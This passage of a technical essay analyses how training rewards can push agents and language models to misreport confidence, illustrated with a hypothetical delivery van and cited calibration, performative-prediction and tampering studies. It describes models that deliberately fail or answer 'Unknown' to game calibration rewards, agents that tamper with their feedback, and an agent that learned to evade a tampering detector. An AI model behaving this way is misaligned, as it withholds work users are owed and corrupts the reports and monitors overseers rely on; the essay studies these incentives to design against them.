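Dispatchers can still make the right decision by raising the threshold, for example by requiring a report of 0.7 when they want to reward beliefs of at least 0.5. Vans with beliefs above 0.5 will raise their reports to 0.7 if necessary, and the others won't find the reward worth such a large change. Hardt and colleagues would count this as a success, because they judge Jury only by whether its decisions fit the original features. But it works badly for self-reports, because a van with a belief of 0.6 now has to misreport to get the treatment it deserves. Dong and colleagues raise a similar objection to the theory, that the best spam filter may work only if legitimate senders also rewrite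 their emails to get past it, so they build a model in which only the spammers respond to the rule.

### Making the report come true

People can also respond to a rule by acquiring the quality it is meant to detect. Podimata distinguishes this from gaming by asking whether changing the feature that the rule measures also changes what the decision-maker cares about. Studying harder makes someone a better student, whereas moving to another school for a higher class rank does not. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem.

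The van can also change the outcome by driving differently. If it reports a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and then takes a slower but more reliable road to make that accurate, the customer may benefit. But it can also make a report accurate by failing. If it reports a chance of 0 and then parks until the deadline has passed, its report is honest and perfectly calibrated, so comparing its reports with outcomes would not reveal a problem.

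Whether this pays depends on how heavily the reward weighs the report. Suppose the van earns 1 if it is on time, minus w times the squared error of its stated confidence, and that nobody acts on the number. Its best report is then its true chance q, and its expected reward is

q − wq(1 − q)

The van can lower q by dawdling, but it can't raise q above what its best driving achieves. With w = 1, the expression simplifies to q², which rises with q, so the van does best by driving as well as it can. With w = 4 and a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.96 = −0.36. The van then does better by arriving late on purpose with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0.

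| Chance of being on time | Expected reward, w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When w is above 1, failing deliberately earns more reward whenever the van's best chance of success is below 1 − 1/w, which is 50 per cent for w = 2 and 75 per cent for w = 4.

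Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for rewards that add a fixed bonus for success to a proper scoring rule. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. If honest reports earn the most under a scheme, it meets the condition exactly when success earns at least as much as failure at the lowest possible confidence. With w = 4, an on-time van with a stated confidence of 0 would get 1 − 4 = −3, while a late one would get 0, so the scheme fails the test.

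Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an agent can earn more by giving up than by trying, whatever the rule's weight, because the penalty for succeeding after stating a confidence near 0 has no limit. At a weight of 1, giving up earns more whenever the chance of success is below about 65 per cent. Developers can prevent this by both using a small enough weight and not allowing stated confidences very close to 0 or 1.

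These conditions limit how far a heavier report loss can remedy misreports. It reduces exaggeration, but beyond some point it also makes failure attractive. Suppose a van earns 1 for being on time, plus β = 0.2 per unit of report, minus w times the squared error. At its best report, its expected reward is 1.2q − wq(1 − q) plus a constant, so it has reason to try its best only if w is at most 1.2. When w = 1.2, its reports are still about 0.08 too high. A larger reward for punctuality would allow a heavier w, but the reader's response is also worth something in parcels here, so β would rise with that reward.

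### What happened to language models

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using the reward with w = 1, on questions from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, with nearly all stated confidences above 0.9. Adding the confidence penalty reduced the error to 0.03, at 62.1 per cent accuracy. On six other datasets the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is a large improvement but still a large error.

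When the same team removed the reward for correctness and kept only the penalty, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. The team also built a guessing game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, with a confidence of 0. With the squared penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model did not give up under the logarithmic score, and its accuracy was 59.5 per cent. The team therefore showed that giving up could earn more reward, but did not observe a model doing this on a realistic dataset while correctness was also rewarded.

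Tan and colleagues did find this with w = 2 and a smaller, three-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, accuracy was lower than with training on correctness alone. It fell from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions, from 42 to 23 on medium ones, and from 21 to 10 on hard ones. This roughly fits the algebra, which predicts that the model will give up on questions it has less than a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. With w = 1, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the correctness-only figures.

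Results on two other datasets fit the formula less well. On the hard questions in BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the comparison model, trained only on correctness, solved 32 per cent, so giving up should often have earned more reward, but accuracy hardly changed with w = 2. On DeepMath, another mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty, even on questions of which the comparison model solved 53 per cent. One plausible explanation is that the model was unlikely to solve most of these questions early in training, and once it stopped trying, it had no successes to learn from. Tan and colleagues leave open when such collapses occur. The formula shows where a model has an incentive to fail, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the model will learn to do so in a given training run.

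By the end of training, some of the model's answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Many users would prefer this to a guess on a question the model would get right one time in five. On DeepMath, however, the model gave this answer instead of solving problems it had been able to solve.

Even a weight of 1, which gives no incentive to fail, can reduce accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks, some of them made up of competition problems. Average accuracy was 4.3 per cent lower with the reward that Damani's team used than with a method that rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, which matched correctness-only training. Ma and colleagues explain this with a proof about overconfident models. If a model's more confident answers are also more often right, an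 update that raises accuracy tends to raise confidence too, whereas better calibration requires confidence to fall, so the two updates partly cancel. The policy with the highest reward is still to answer as well as possible and state an honest confidence, so the lost accuracy comes from interference during learning.

The evidence on separating the two rewards is mixed. Damani and colleagues tried a version in which the calibration reward affected only the text about confidence, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy held up at 62.0 per cent, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for joint training. Their joint reward also barely reduced accuracy on their own mathematics problems, where it was 72.7 per cent compared with 72.9. Separation is not the only difference between the methods, because Ma's team also scores confidence partly against the share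 of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than whether a single answer is right.

### Learners that change their own data

The van that parks spoils only its current trip, but an agent may also be able to make its later reports easier to get right. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when learners do this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that an incentive can exist without the learner acting on it, because the training method may hide it. For example, a recommender system could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. But if each update considers only the current click, the system may never learn to do so.

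Researchers built two small tests in which a learner can improve its accuracy or reward in an unintended way. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, so the learner can accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and the software regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction of above 0.5 for the second number.

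The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step, but the training counts only the current step's reward, so the learner should defect. A plain policy gradient method defected, while population-based training often led to cooperation. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, also led to cooperation, even without any selection among copies. It cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its estimate for cooperating includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

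Krueger's team also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users. To prevent this, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. The rotation nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender.

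The tests make the unintended strategy unusually easy to find, so they don't measure how common it is elsewhere. But they show that the wording of the reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent will learn. For example, a van trained only on the score of each trip may have no tendency to arrange easy trips for itself. But if the company trains twenty vans and repeatedly copies those with the best scores, it may select for that tendency without changing the reward.

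### How well the analogy holds

Applicants know the rule, have settled preferences and must give something up to change their features. A network may have no representation of the rule. Training updates shape its reports, and once training ends, it no longer gains or loses anything by changing them.

Keeping the reward rule secret from an agent does little to prevent the agent from exploiting it. Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping a classifier secret is unreliable even with people, because outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Training exposes a network to many such decisions and adjusts it according to the results. If the reader's response affects the reward, and training adjusts the report in response to the reward, the network can learn to exploit a rule that nobody has described to it.

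The assumption that subjects find their best response matters more. If training brings the van's expected reward only to within ε of the maximum, its report can lie anywhere within √(ε/λ) of the reward-maximising one. In the first example, with β = 0.2 and λ = 1, misreporting gained only 0.01, so a van that comes within 0.01 of the maximum might report honestly or as much as 0.2 too high. The formula gives the direction in which reward pushes the report and how the push depends on β and λ, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the error when incentives are small. The w = 4 example depends less on this assumption, because failing on purpose earns 0.36 more than an honest attempt. Even an agent that optimises loosely therefore has a substantial incentive to fail, provided it tries failing at some point during training.

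An agent may also depart from its best response in the current round to gain reward later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider agents who give up some reward now to mislead a decision-maker who is still learning about them. If the van's training counts later rewards, and dispatchers keep revising their correction, a report could earn reward by changing the next correction. The paper proposes that the decision-maker wait before using what it learns. If the agent values each round at γ times the one before, a delay of D rounds limits the reward it will give up in any round to γ^D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.05 for a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0003 for 100. With λ = 1, a report would then stray from its one-round best by at most about 0.23 and 0.02, respectively. Waiting therefore shrinks the extra distortion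 but doesn't change the ordinary shift of β/(2λ).

The theory's predictions are least realistic at thresholds. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out that perfectly rational subjects with full information would produce sudden jumps in the data that researchers often don't observe. The pile of reports at 0.5, with nothing between 0.3 and 0.5, is a jump of this kind. A network trained by policy gradient would probably produce something smoother. If its belief is 0.31 and its reports vary by only a few points around that, it will almost never report 0.5 and collect the bonus, so the report loss will keep its reports close to its belief. If its belief is 0.48, the same variation will often take it past the threshold, and it will learn to stay above it. There will therefore probably still be too many reports just above a threshold,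 though perhaps not a clean gap below it.

Corrections that rely on an exact best response are also fragile. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose responses depend on biases such as an exaggerated fear of loss. The two failures it describes can occur even if networks don't share these biases, because they require only that subjects respond differently than the rule's designer expected. The rule rejects people who deserve acceptance if they change their features less than expected, and accepts the wrong people if they change them more. Raising the van's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can cause the first failure. A network trained under the old threshold and then left unchanged won't raise its reports to meet the new one, so honest reports of 0.6 would fall below it even though the van deserves the better treatment. The correction works only if the network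 trains again under the new rule.

A reader can correct for a constant offset by subtracting it. The network can't adapt to this once training has stopped, and in the linear case adapting wouldn't increase its reward anyway. The reader still has to measure the offset, ideally in each kind of situation where β might differ.

A more cautious approach doesn't model the agent's choices. Podimata describes an algorithm that assumes only a limit on how far subjects move their features, and works whether or not they move them optimally. For the van, this means finding the most its reports ever differ from its beliefs. If that limit is 0.1, a report of 0.7 means a belief between 0.6 and 0.8. Dispatchers can act on that range without knowing why the report differs from the belief, although they will have to treat alike some vans that exact reports would have distinguished.

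## How does reward reach the report during training, and what does a stop-gradient block?

The formulas so far describe the report that earns the van the most reward. Whether training pushes the van towards that report depends on how the reward enters each update. Developers can therefore remove some incentives to misreport by cutting the path from the reward to the report, without changing the reward itself.

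A network's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its layers. For each update, software computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. For each parameter, the software multiplies the effects along every path from that parameter to the loss, then adds the products. The update moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Removing a path from the sum removes that path's influence on the parameter's update.

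### Three routes from reward to report

Here r is the report, h is the internal state that the middle layers produce, and ∂x/∂y is the rate at which x changes with y.

In a bottleneck, the policy receives only the report, so the task loss depends on it directly. A parameter u in the report head has the gradient

[∂(task loss)/∂r + λ × ∂(report loss)/∂r] × ∂r/∂u

The first term in the brackets rewards misreporting because it moves the report in whatever direction helps the policy, regardless of what the report is supposed to mean. Suppose the best road depends on whether it is raining, and the van's policy receives only the reported chance of being on time. If that chance is 0.7 in either weather, an honest report gives the policy no information about the rain. A head that reports 0.72 in the rain and 0.68 when it is dry lets the policy choose the right road. With λ = 1, this code adds only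 0.0004 to the report loss, so the added reward outweighs the added loss if one more parcel arrives on time in every thousand trips. Dispatchers would mistake the weather signal for a difference in confidence.

With a squared report loss, the report settles at b + β/(2λ), as in the previous section, but β is now the rate at which the task loss falls as the report rises. This happens even if no dispatcher responds to the report. A policy gradient credits only sampled outputs, so if the network computes its report rather than sampling it, the report gets no credit for the dispatchers' response.

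With a side head, the policy doesn't receive the report. A parameter in the head has the gradient λ × ∂(report loss)/∂r × ∂r/∂u, which contains no reward at all. The reward enters only through the layers that the head and the policy share. A parameter v in those layers has the gradient

[∂(task loss)/∂h + λ × ∂(report loss)/∂h] × ∂h/∂v

The first term changes the internal state to improve the driving, which also changes the report because the report head takes that state as input. But the term doesn't depend on how the report affects reward, so it can move the report in either direction. This drift is a mistake rather than a misreport, and the report loss counteracts it as long as there are new labels to train on.

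A sampled report is itself one of the agent's actions. Averaged over many samples, a policy gradient changes each parameter v in proportion to

(reward that followed) × ∂(log probability of the report)/∂v

Here the term that can favor misreporting is the whole reward, since it includes the effects of everything readers did in response. For the van that believes its chance is 0.6, with β = 0.2 and λ = 1, a report of 0.6 brings an average reward of 0.12, leaving out the reward common to all reports. A report of 0.7 brings 0.14 minus 0.01 for inaccuracy, or 0.13. If the van sometimes samples each number, training makes 0.7 more common. Language models sample their words, so reward can reach their stated confidences, chains of thought and confessions by this route.

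### Holding the outcome fixed

A stop-gradient is an instruction that passes a value forward through a computation but blocks the training signal from flowing back through it. The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow both provide one. It isn't a mathematical function, because a function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, and the software treats the slope of a stop-gradient as 0.

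Treutlein and Hudson worked out in an essay what happens when a stop-gradient holds the outcome fixed, and Oesterheld and colleagues extended the result to more than two outcomes. In the earlier example where warned customers go out, the van's expected score has the slope 4(f(p) − p) + 0.2(4p − 2). The second term is there because the report changes the chance of being on time, f(p). A stop-gradient on that chance deletes the term and leaves 4(f(p) − p). For any smooth proper scoring rule, what remains is

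G″(p) × (f(p) − p)

where G″(p) is the curvature of the honest forecaster's expected score. If this curvature is positive, the expression is zero only when f(p) = p. The only resting points are therefore honest fixed points, which are the same as the performatively stable reports. The ends of the scale are no exception, since updates leave a report of 1 in place only if it makes success certain.

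Suppose the van starts by reporting 0.9, the report that scores best. In each round, developers record how often the van is on time and retrain it to report that frequency, because that is the best report for a van that is on time that often.

| Round | Report | Resulting chance of being on time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.804 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.804 | 0.8008 | 0.681 |
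| 4 | 0.8008 | 0.80016 | 0.680 |

The error shrinks to a fifth of its size in each round, and the report approaches 0.8. Smaller gradient steps also bring the report to 0.8, but more slowly. With a step size of 0.05, each update removes 16 per cent of the remaining distance, so the van needs 27 updates to get within 0.001 of 0.8.

The van's score falls throughout retraining, even though each round is calculated to raise it. If the chance stayed at 0.82, changing the report from 0.9 to 0.82 would raise the expected score from 0.692 to 0.705. But the lower report also lowers the chance to 0.804, so the expected score falls to 0.684. A developer who watched only the average score would conclude that training was making the van worse.

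Retraining in rounds converges to a nearby fixed point if the report's influence there is between −1 and +1. If raising the report by one point lowered the chance by 1.5 points, a report 0.05 too high would lead to one 0.075 too low, and then to one 0.11 too high. Small gradient steps avoid this overshooting. Treutlein and Hudson prove that such steps converge to a nearby fixed point whenever the influence is below +1, however negative it is.

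Developers usually see individual outcomes rather than exact frequencies. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove that updates from single outcomes still converge to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough, with an error inversely proportional to the number of updates. If the influence exceeds a threshold set by the shape of the loss, gradient descent can fail to converge at any step size. In their experiments, publishing a new model after every observation generally worked better when the influence was weak, and collecting several observations before publishing generally worked better when it was strong.

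If there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one training reaches. In the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, predictions of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate. Their formula implies that small updates push predictions between 60 and 90 per cent up to 90, and those between 10 and 60 per cent down to 10. A forecaster that starts at 65 per cent therefore ends up accurately predicting a 90 per cent chance of a run, while one that starts at 55 ends up accurately predicting a 10 per cent chance. The stop-gradient removes the incentive to choose between these outcomes, but the bank's survival then depends on how the network was initialised.

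A forecaster can also acquire this property without an explicit stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson describe a system that learns only from historical records, which its forecasts could not have affected. Such a system may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to steer events. They don't claim this is guaranteed, because even correct training incentives don't determine how a model will behave in new situations.

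### Why a policy gradient leads back to 0.9

The stop-gradient result depends on how training uses the score. Suppose the van reports p = 0.9. On the 82 per cent of trips when it is on time, its score is 1 − 2(1 − p)², with a slope of +0.4. On the other 18 per cent, its score is 1 − 2p², with a slope of −3.6. The average slope is −0.32, so training lowers the report. The calculation treats each trip's outcome as a fixed 1 or 0, so the derivative leaves out the possibility that a different report would have changed the outcome. Differentiating the score of an observed outcome therefore has the same effect as putting a stop-gradient on the chance of being on time.

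A policy gradient compares the scores that followed different reports. If the van samples 0.8 on some trips and 0.9 on others, the average scores are 0.680 and 0.692, so training makes 0.9 more common. The average for 0.9 already includes the extra on-time trips that this report causes, so the method can exploit the report's influence without a model of how it works. At a report of 0.85, the derivative of the observed score averages −0.16, which pushes the report down, while the policy gradient follows the full slope of +0.12, which pushes it up.

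Q-learning also returns to 0.9, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, because it estimates the score that follows each report and picks the report with the highest estimate. So a reader of the van's reports who knows only that training used a proper scoring rule can't tell whether to expect 0.8 or 0.9. They also need to know whether training differentiated the score or treated it as a reward.

For many language models, this makes little difference. Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that wrote its answer first and its confidence afterwards, so the stated confidence couldn't affect whether the answer was right. A model that states its confidence before doing the work, or whose users decide what to do next based on it, is more like the van, because its stated confidence can affect the outcome.

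The same distinction affects how developers measure regret, the gap between a forecaster's total score and the score of the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues score the alternative on the outcomes that occurred. Under their assumptions, regret per forecast then falls to zero if and only if the average gap between the reports and the true chances also falls to zero. If the alternative's reports can change the outcomes, a van must report 0.9 to have zero regret.

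### Scoring a report that nobody acted on

Developers can't differentiate a sampled report in the same way, but they can separate the report that people act on from the one that training updates. The technique comes from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which studies agents that tamper with their own feedback. The agent samples two actions independently from the same policy and carries out one. A supervisor rates the other, and the update changes only the probability of the rated action.

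Suppose the action that the agent carries out tampers with the feedback and adds c to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The tampering then contributes

(average of c) × (average slope of the log probability of the rated action)

to the expected update. The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. The tampering therefore cancels out on average, and the agent has no incentive to do it. This proof requires c to be the same for every action the supervisor might rate. It wouldn't cover an agent that persuaded the supervisor to favour one particular action. The method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of a single action, because training looks no further ahead.

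Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. When a simulated supervisor rated the action that the agent took, a policy gradient agent tampered in 18 per cent. Decoupling, in which the supervisor rates an independently drawn action instead, reduced this to 6 per cent. An agent whose feedback came from outside the simulated world also tampered in 6 per cent, although it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from rating single actions rather than from decoupling. For a Q-learning agent, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Each result averages only two training runs, although the runs differed little.

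For the van, software would draw two reports, show one to dispatchers and score the other against the trip's outcome. If the shown reports are all close to 0.9, the chance of being on time is about 0.82 whichever report is scored. A scored report of 0.8 then has an expected score of 0.704, compared with 0.692 for 0.9, so training moves towards honesty. The procedure also removes the incentive to report high to keep the second van away and earn more parcels, because those parcels depend on the report that dispatchers saw and add the same amount to the reward whatever the scored report is.

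*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a wider method. Developers draw a causal diagram and mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They reward the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, they replace the delicate part's actual state with the state it would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

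In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If training scores every plan as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. The agent can still respond to events it did not seek, so if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

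The delicate part of the van's environment is what dispatchers do after reading the report. Developers could score each trip as though dispatchers had seen a standard report for that route, but they would need to know what would have happened to the parcels in that case. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't determine this, except for effects over a single time step. Developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

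Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects either. Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to the news recommender that Krueger's team had built, marking users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

### Where to cut

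For a report head, developers can cut connections inside the network. Which signals get through depends on the place.

| Design | Reward adjusts the head | Reward adjusts the layers the head reads | Report loss adjusts the layers the policy uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, no cut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bottleneck, cut between report and policy loss | No | No | Yes |
| Side head, no cut | No | Yes | Yes |
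| Side head, cut between head and shared layers | No | Yes | No |
| Separate networks | No | No | No |
| New head on a frozen policy | No | Not any more | No |

A stop-gradient between the report and the policy loss lets the policy use the report but keeps the reward from changing the report. The van could not learn to encode the weather in its reported confidence to help the policy. It would also perform worse if the weather mattered, because the policy would receive only what the head had been trained on labels to report. Developers would have to notice that rain was missing from the list of concepts and add it.

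A stop-gradient between a side head and the shared layers instead keeps the report loss from changing the policy. The reward still changes the layers that the head reads, so it can still affect the report. This placement can be useful because the head reads a state that the report loss hasn't altered. But the head can report only what the policy retains. If nothing in the van's reward depends on whether the customer is at home, the layers may discard that information, and the head can't recover it.

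Separate networks block both signals, but they require training and running a second network. A larger problem is that the report then describes the second network's estimate. If that network outputs 0.8 while the van drives as though its chance were 0.6, dispatchers learn something about the traffic but little about the van.

Feeding the separate network's estimate into the policy restores the connection. In *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) do this in three stages. They learn a compact code for the hidden features that matter, train a network to infer that code from what the agent has seen so far, and then train a policy that receives the inferred belief. In one of their test worlds, one of three boxes holds a reward of 1, and the agent can ask a sphinx which box it is, which reduces its reward by 0.2. A correct belief assigns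 each box a probability of one third until the agent asks, and then assigns a probability of 1 to the right box. An agent that asks and remembers the answer earns 0.8, while one that guesses earns 0.33 on average.

This design needs recorded experience labelled with the true state of the world, which is easy to get in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. If the records come from a policy that acts at random, as Wang and colleagues suggest they might, the belief network may get little training on the situations a skilled policy reaches. The reward still has some influence, because the first stage keeps the features that help predict it. Those features are codes rather than named concepts, so people would need another head to read them.

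Training a new head after freezing the policy guarantees that the two can't adapt to each other. But this method provides no reports while the policy is still learning, and training the policy further may make the head out of date.

None of these cuts helps with a sampled report, because its reward doesn't travel through a connection in the network. Developers have to change which reward the update uses, as OpenAI did when it scored confessions for honesty alone. That is enough for a confession, which comes too late to change what it describes. In the van example, though, a policy gradient on accuracy alone still leads to 0.9 unless nobody acted on the scored report.

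### Rewards computed from a model's internals

All these methods try to stop reward from influencing what the report says. Some researchers instead want to compute a reward from the model's internal state. For example, if a head indicated that the van expected to mislead a customer, training could subtract a point.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objected in 2022 that such training partly produces better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". The penalty's gradient flows back through the head into the layers that the head reads. Training can lower the penalty either by stopping the van from planning to mislead anyone or by changing how the same plan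 is represented so that the head doesn't detect it.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts this argument for language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he argues that it doesn't apply to every design. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain must compute some of its rewards from its own beliefs. Byrnes holds that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that prediction errors update the beliefs while reward updates the desires. He pictures desire as a score that the brain assigns to each thought or plan. Reward therefore produces no gradient that directly makes the beliefs harder to read.

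This amounts to a stop-gradient between the reward and the beliefs, but Byrnes soon added a correction about its limits. Suppose the system can already think of two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. No gradient creates the undetected plan or makes the beliefs favour it. But if the system happens to try that plan, it avoids the penalty, and a kind of policy gradient makes the plan more common. The system could also approach such a plan gradually if partial versions earned some reward. Byrnes still considers the design much less hopeless than training a language model this way, because reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs.

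The apple-collecting agents provide some evidence for the correction. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of tampering and penalised a new agent whenever the detector fired. The detector had caught all tampering by a standard agent that wasn't used to train it. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 per cent of episodes. The detector's input was the agent's behaviour rather than its internals, and the detector's output entered training only as a reward. So an agent can learn to evade a detector even when no gradient flows through the detector.

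The dispute continues because developers disagree about what they would lose. In its essay *intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes current training as a cycle of training, testing and adjusting, and argues for steering a model while it learns. Interpretability also supplies tools for auditing finished models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says the main fear is damage to those tools. He agrees that it would be bad if leading companies broke them to gain capabilities, but defends the research, partly because companies would find it very inconvenient to rebuild their training systems around such methods.

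### What still gets through

A stop-gradient controls individual updates, but developers also choose which trained models to keep. If they train several vans and keep the one with the highest average score, they will favour one that reports 0.9 over one that reports 0.8. The expected scores differ by only 0.012, so the developers would need about 17,000 trips from each van for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With a few hundred trips, the choice would be mostly luck, but a large company could easily collect enough data to select for exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues give the same warning about searches over hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Krueger and colleagues point out that population-based training is more direct, because it repeatedly copies the parameters of successful learners, as well as their settings, within one run.

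The policy can also change the data from which the head learns. A van that comes to prefer the motorway supplies no new labels from the back roads, so its reports about them may become unreliable. This can happen even if unreliable reports don't increase the reward. If the reward also counts the accuracy of the report, the policy has an incentive to choose predictable trips, or to park until the deadline has passed. A stop-gradient inside the network doesn't remove that incentive, because the policy gradient credits the choice of road with the whole reward.

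Drift in shared layers becomes more serious when training on labels stops. Suppose the company freezes the head and keeps training the van to drive. Each update can change the internal state that the head reads, and no report loss corrects for the change. The reports may then be wrong even though the head passed every test when it was first trained.

Finally, an honest fixed point may be a bad outcome. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct problems where the only stable model has the worst possible performance once its influence on the data is counted, and repeated retraining can still lead straight to it. The van's scoring rule allows the same thing. If the only fixed point were 0.5 and the report's influence were 0.75, a report of 0.5 would have the lowest expected score of any report, 0.5, while a report of 1 would score 0.75. This counts against stability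 for a company that wants accurate predictions for their own sake. It matters less for dispatchers, because the report of 1 scores better but overstates a true chance of 0.875. They have more reason to worry about what an honest report causes, as in the bank run.

There may also be no fixed point. In Hudson's intensive care example, a predicted risk of death above 70 per cent triggers care that lowers the risk from 90 per cent to 20. If updates treat the outcome as fixed, they push any prediction above 70 per cent down and any other prediction up, so the prediction hovers around 70. Under the quadratic rule with small steps, it would be above the threshold about 29 per cent of the time, so about 29 per cent of patients would get the extra care. Since 70 per cent of all patients would die, the forecast would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though most patients would go without care that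 would have helped them.

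## What happens to concept and belief heads trained together with a task?

Most of the evidence on joint training comes from image classifiers, which don't act or earn reward. Their task loss takes the place of the van's reward. A classifier's report can't change the picture it describes, and no dispatcher responds to the report, so if the task distorts the report, it must do so through the training signal that flows back into the head.

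### Three orders of training

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and a task network turns those scores into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair:

- Independent training teaches the concept network from the concept labels and the task network from the true concepts. The two networks meet only when someone uses the model.
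- Sequential training teaches the concept network first, then trains the task network on the scores that the concept network produces.
- Joint training teaches both at once, on the weighted sum of their losses.

The task loss can change the concept scores only in joint training, so comparing a sequentially trained head with a jointly trained one is the closest these studies come to measuring a head before and after exposure to the task.

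| Training | Error in knee grade | Error in bird species | Error in knee concepts | Error in bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, concepts read by a probe | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors. Joint training raised the error in the knee concepts by about 3 per cent, though the error margins overlap, and slightly lowered the error in the bird concepts. So training alongside the task reduced the heads' accuracy little, if at all. In the last row, a simple probe on a network that had never learned the concepts made nearly three times as many errors about birds, which is relevant to the idea of adding a new head to a frozen network.

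Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the model's concepts matched the true ones. But joint training cut the error in identifying bird species by more than four percentage points while making the concepts only slightly more accurate. One explanation is that the concept scores had begun to carry information other than the concepts.

### A correct report with a code in it

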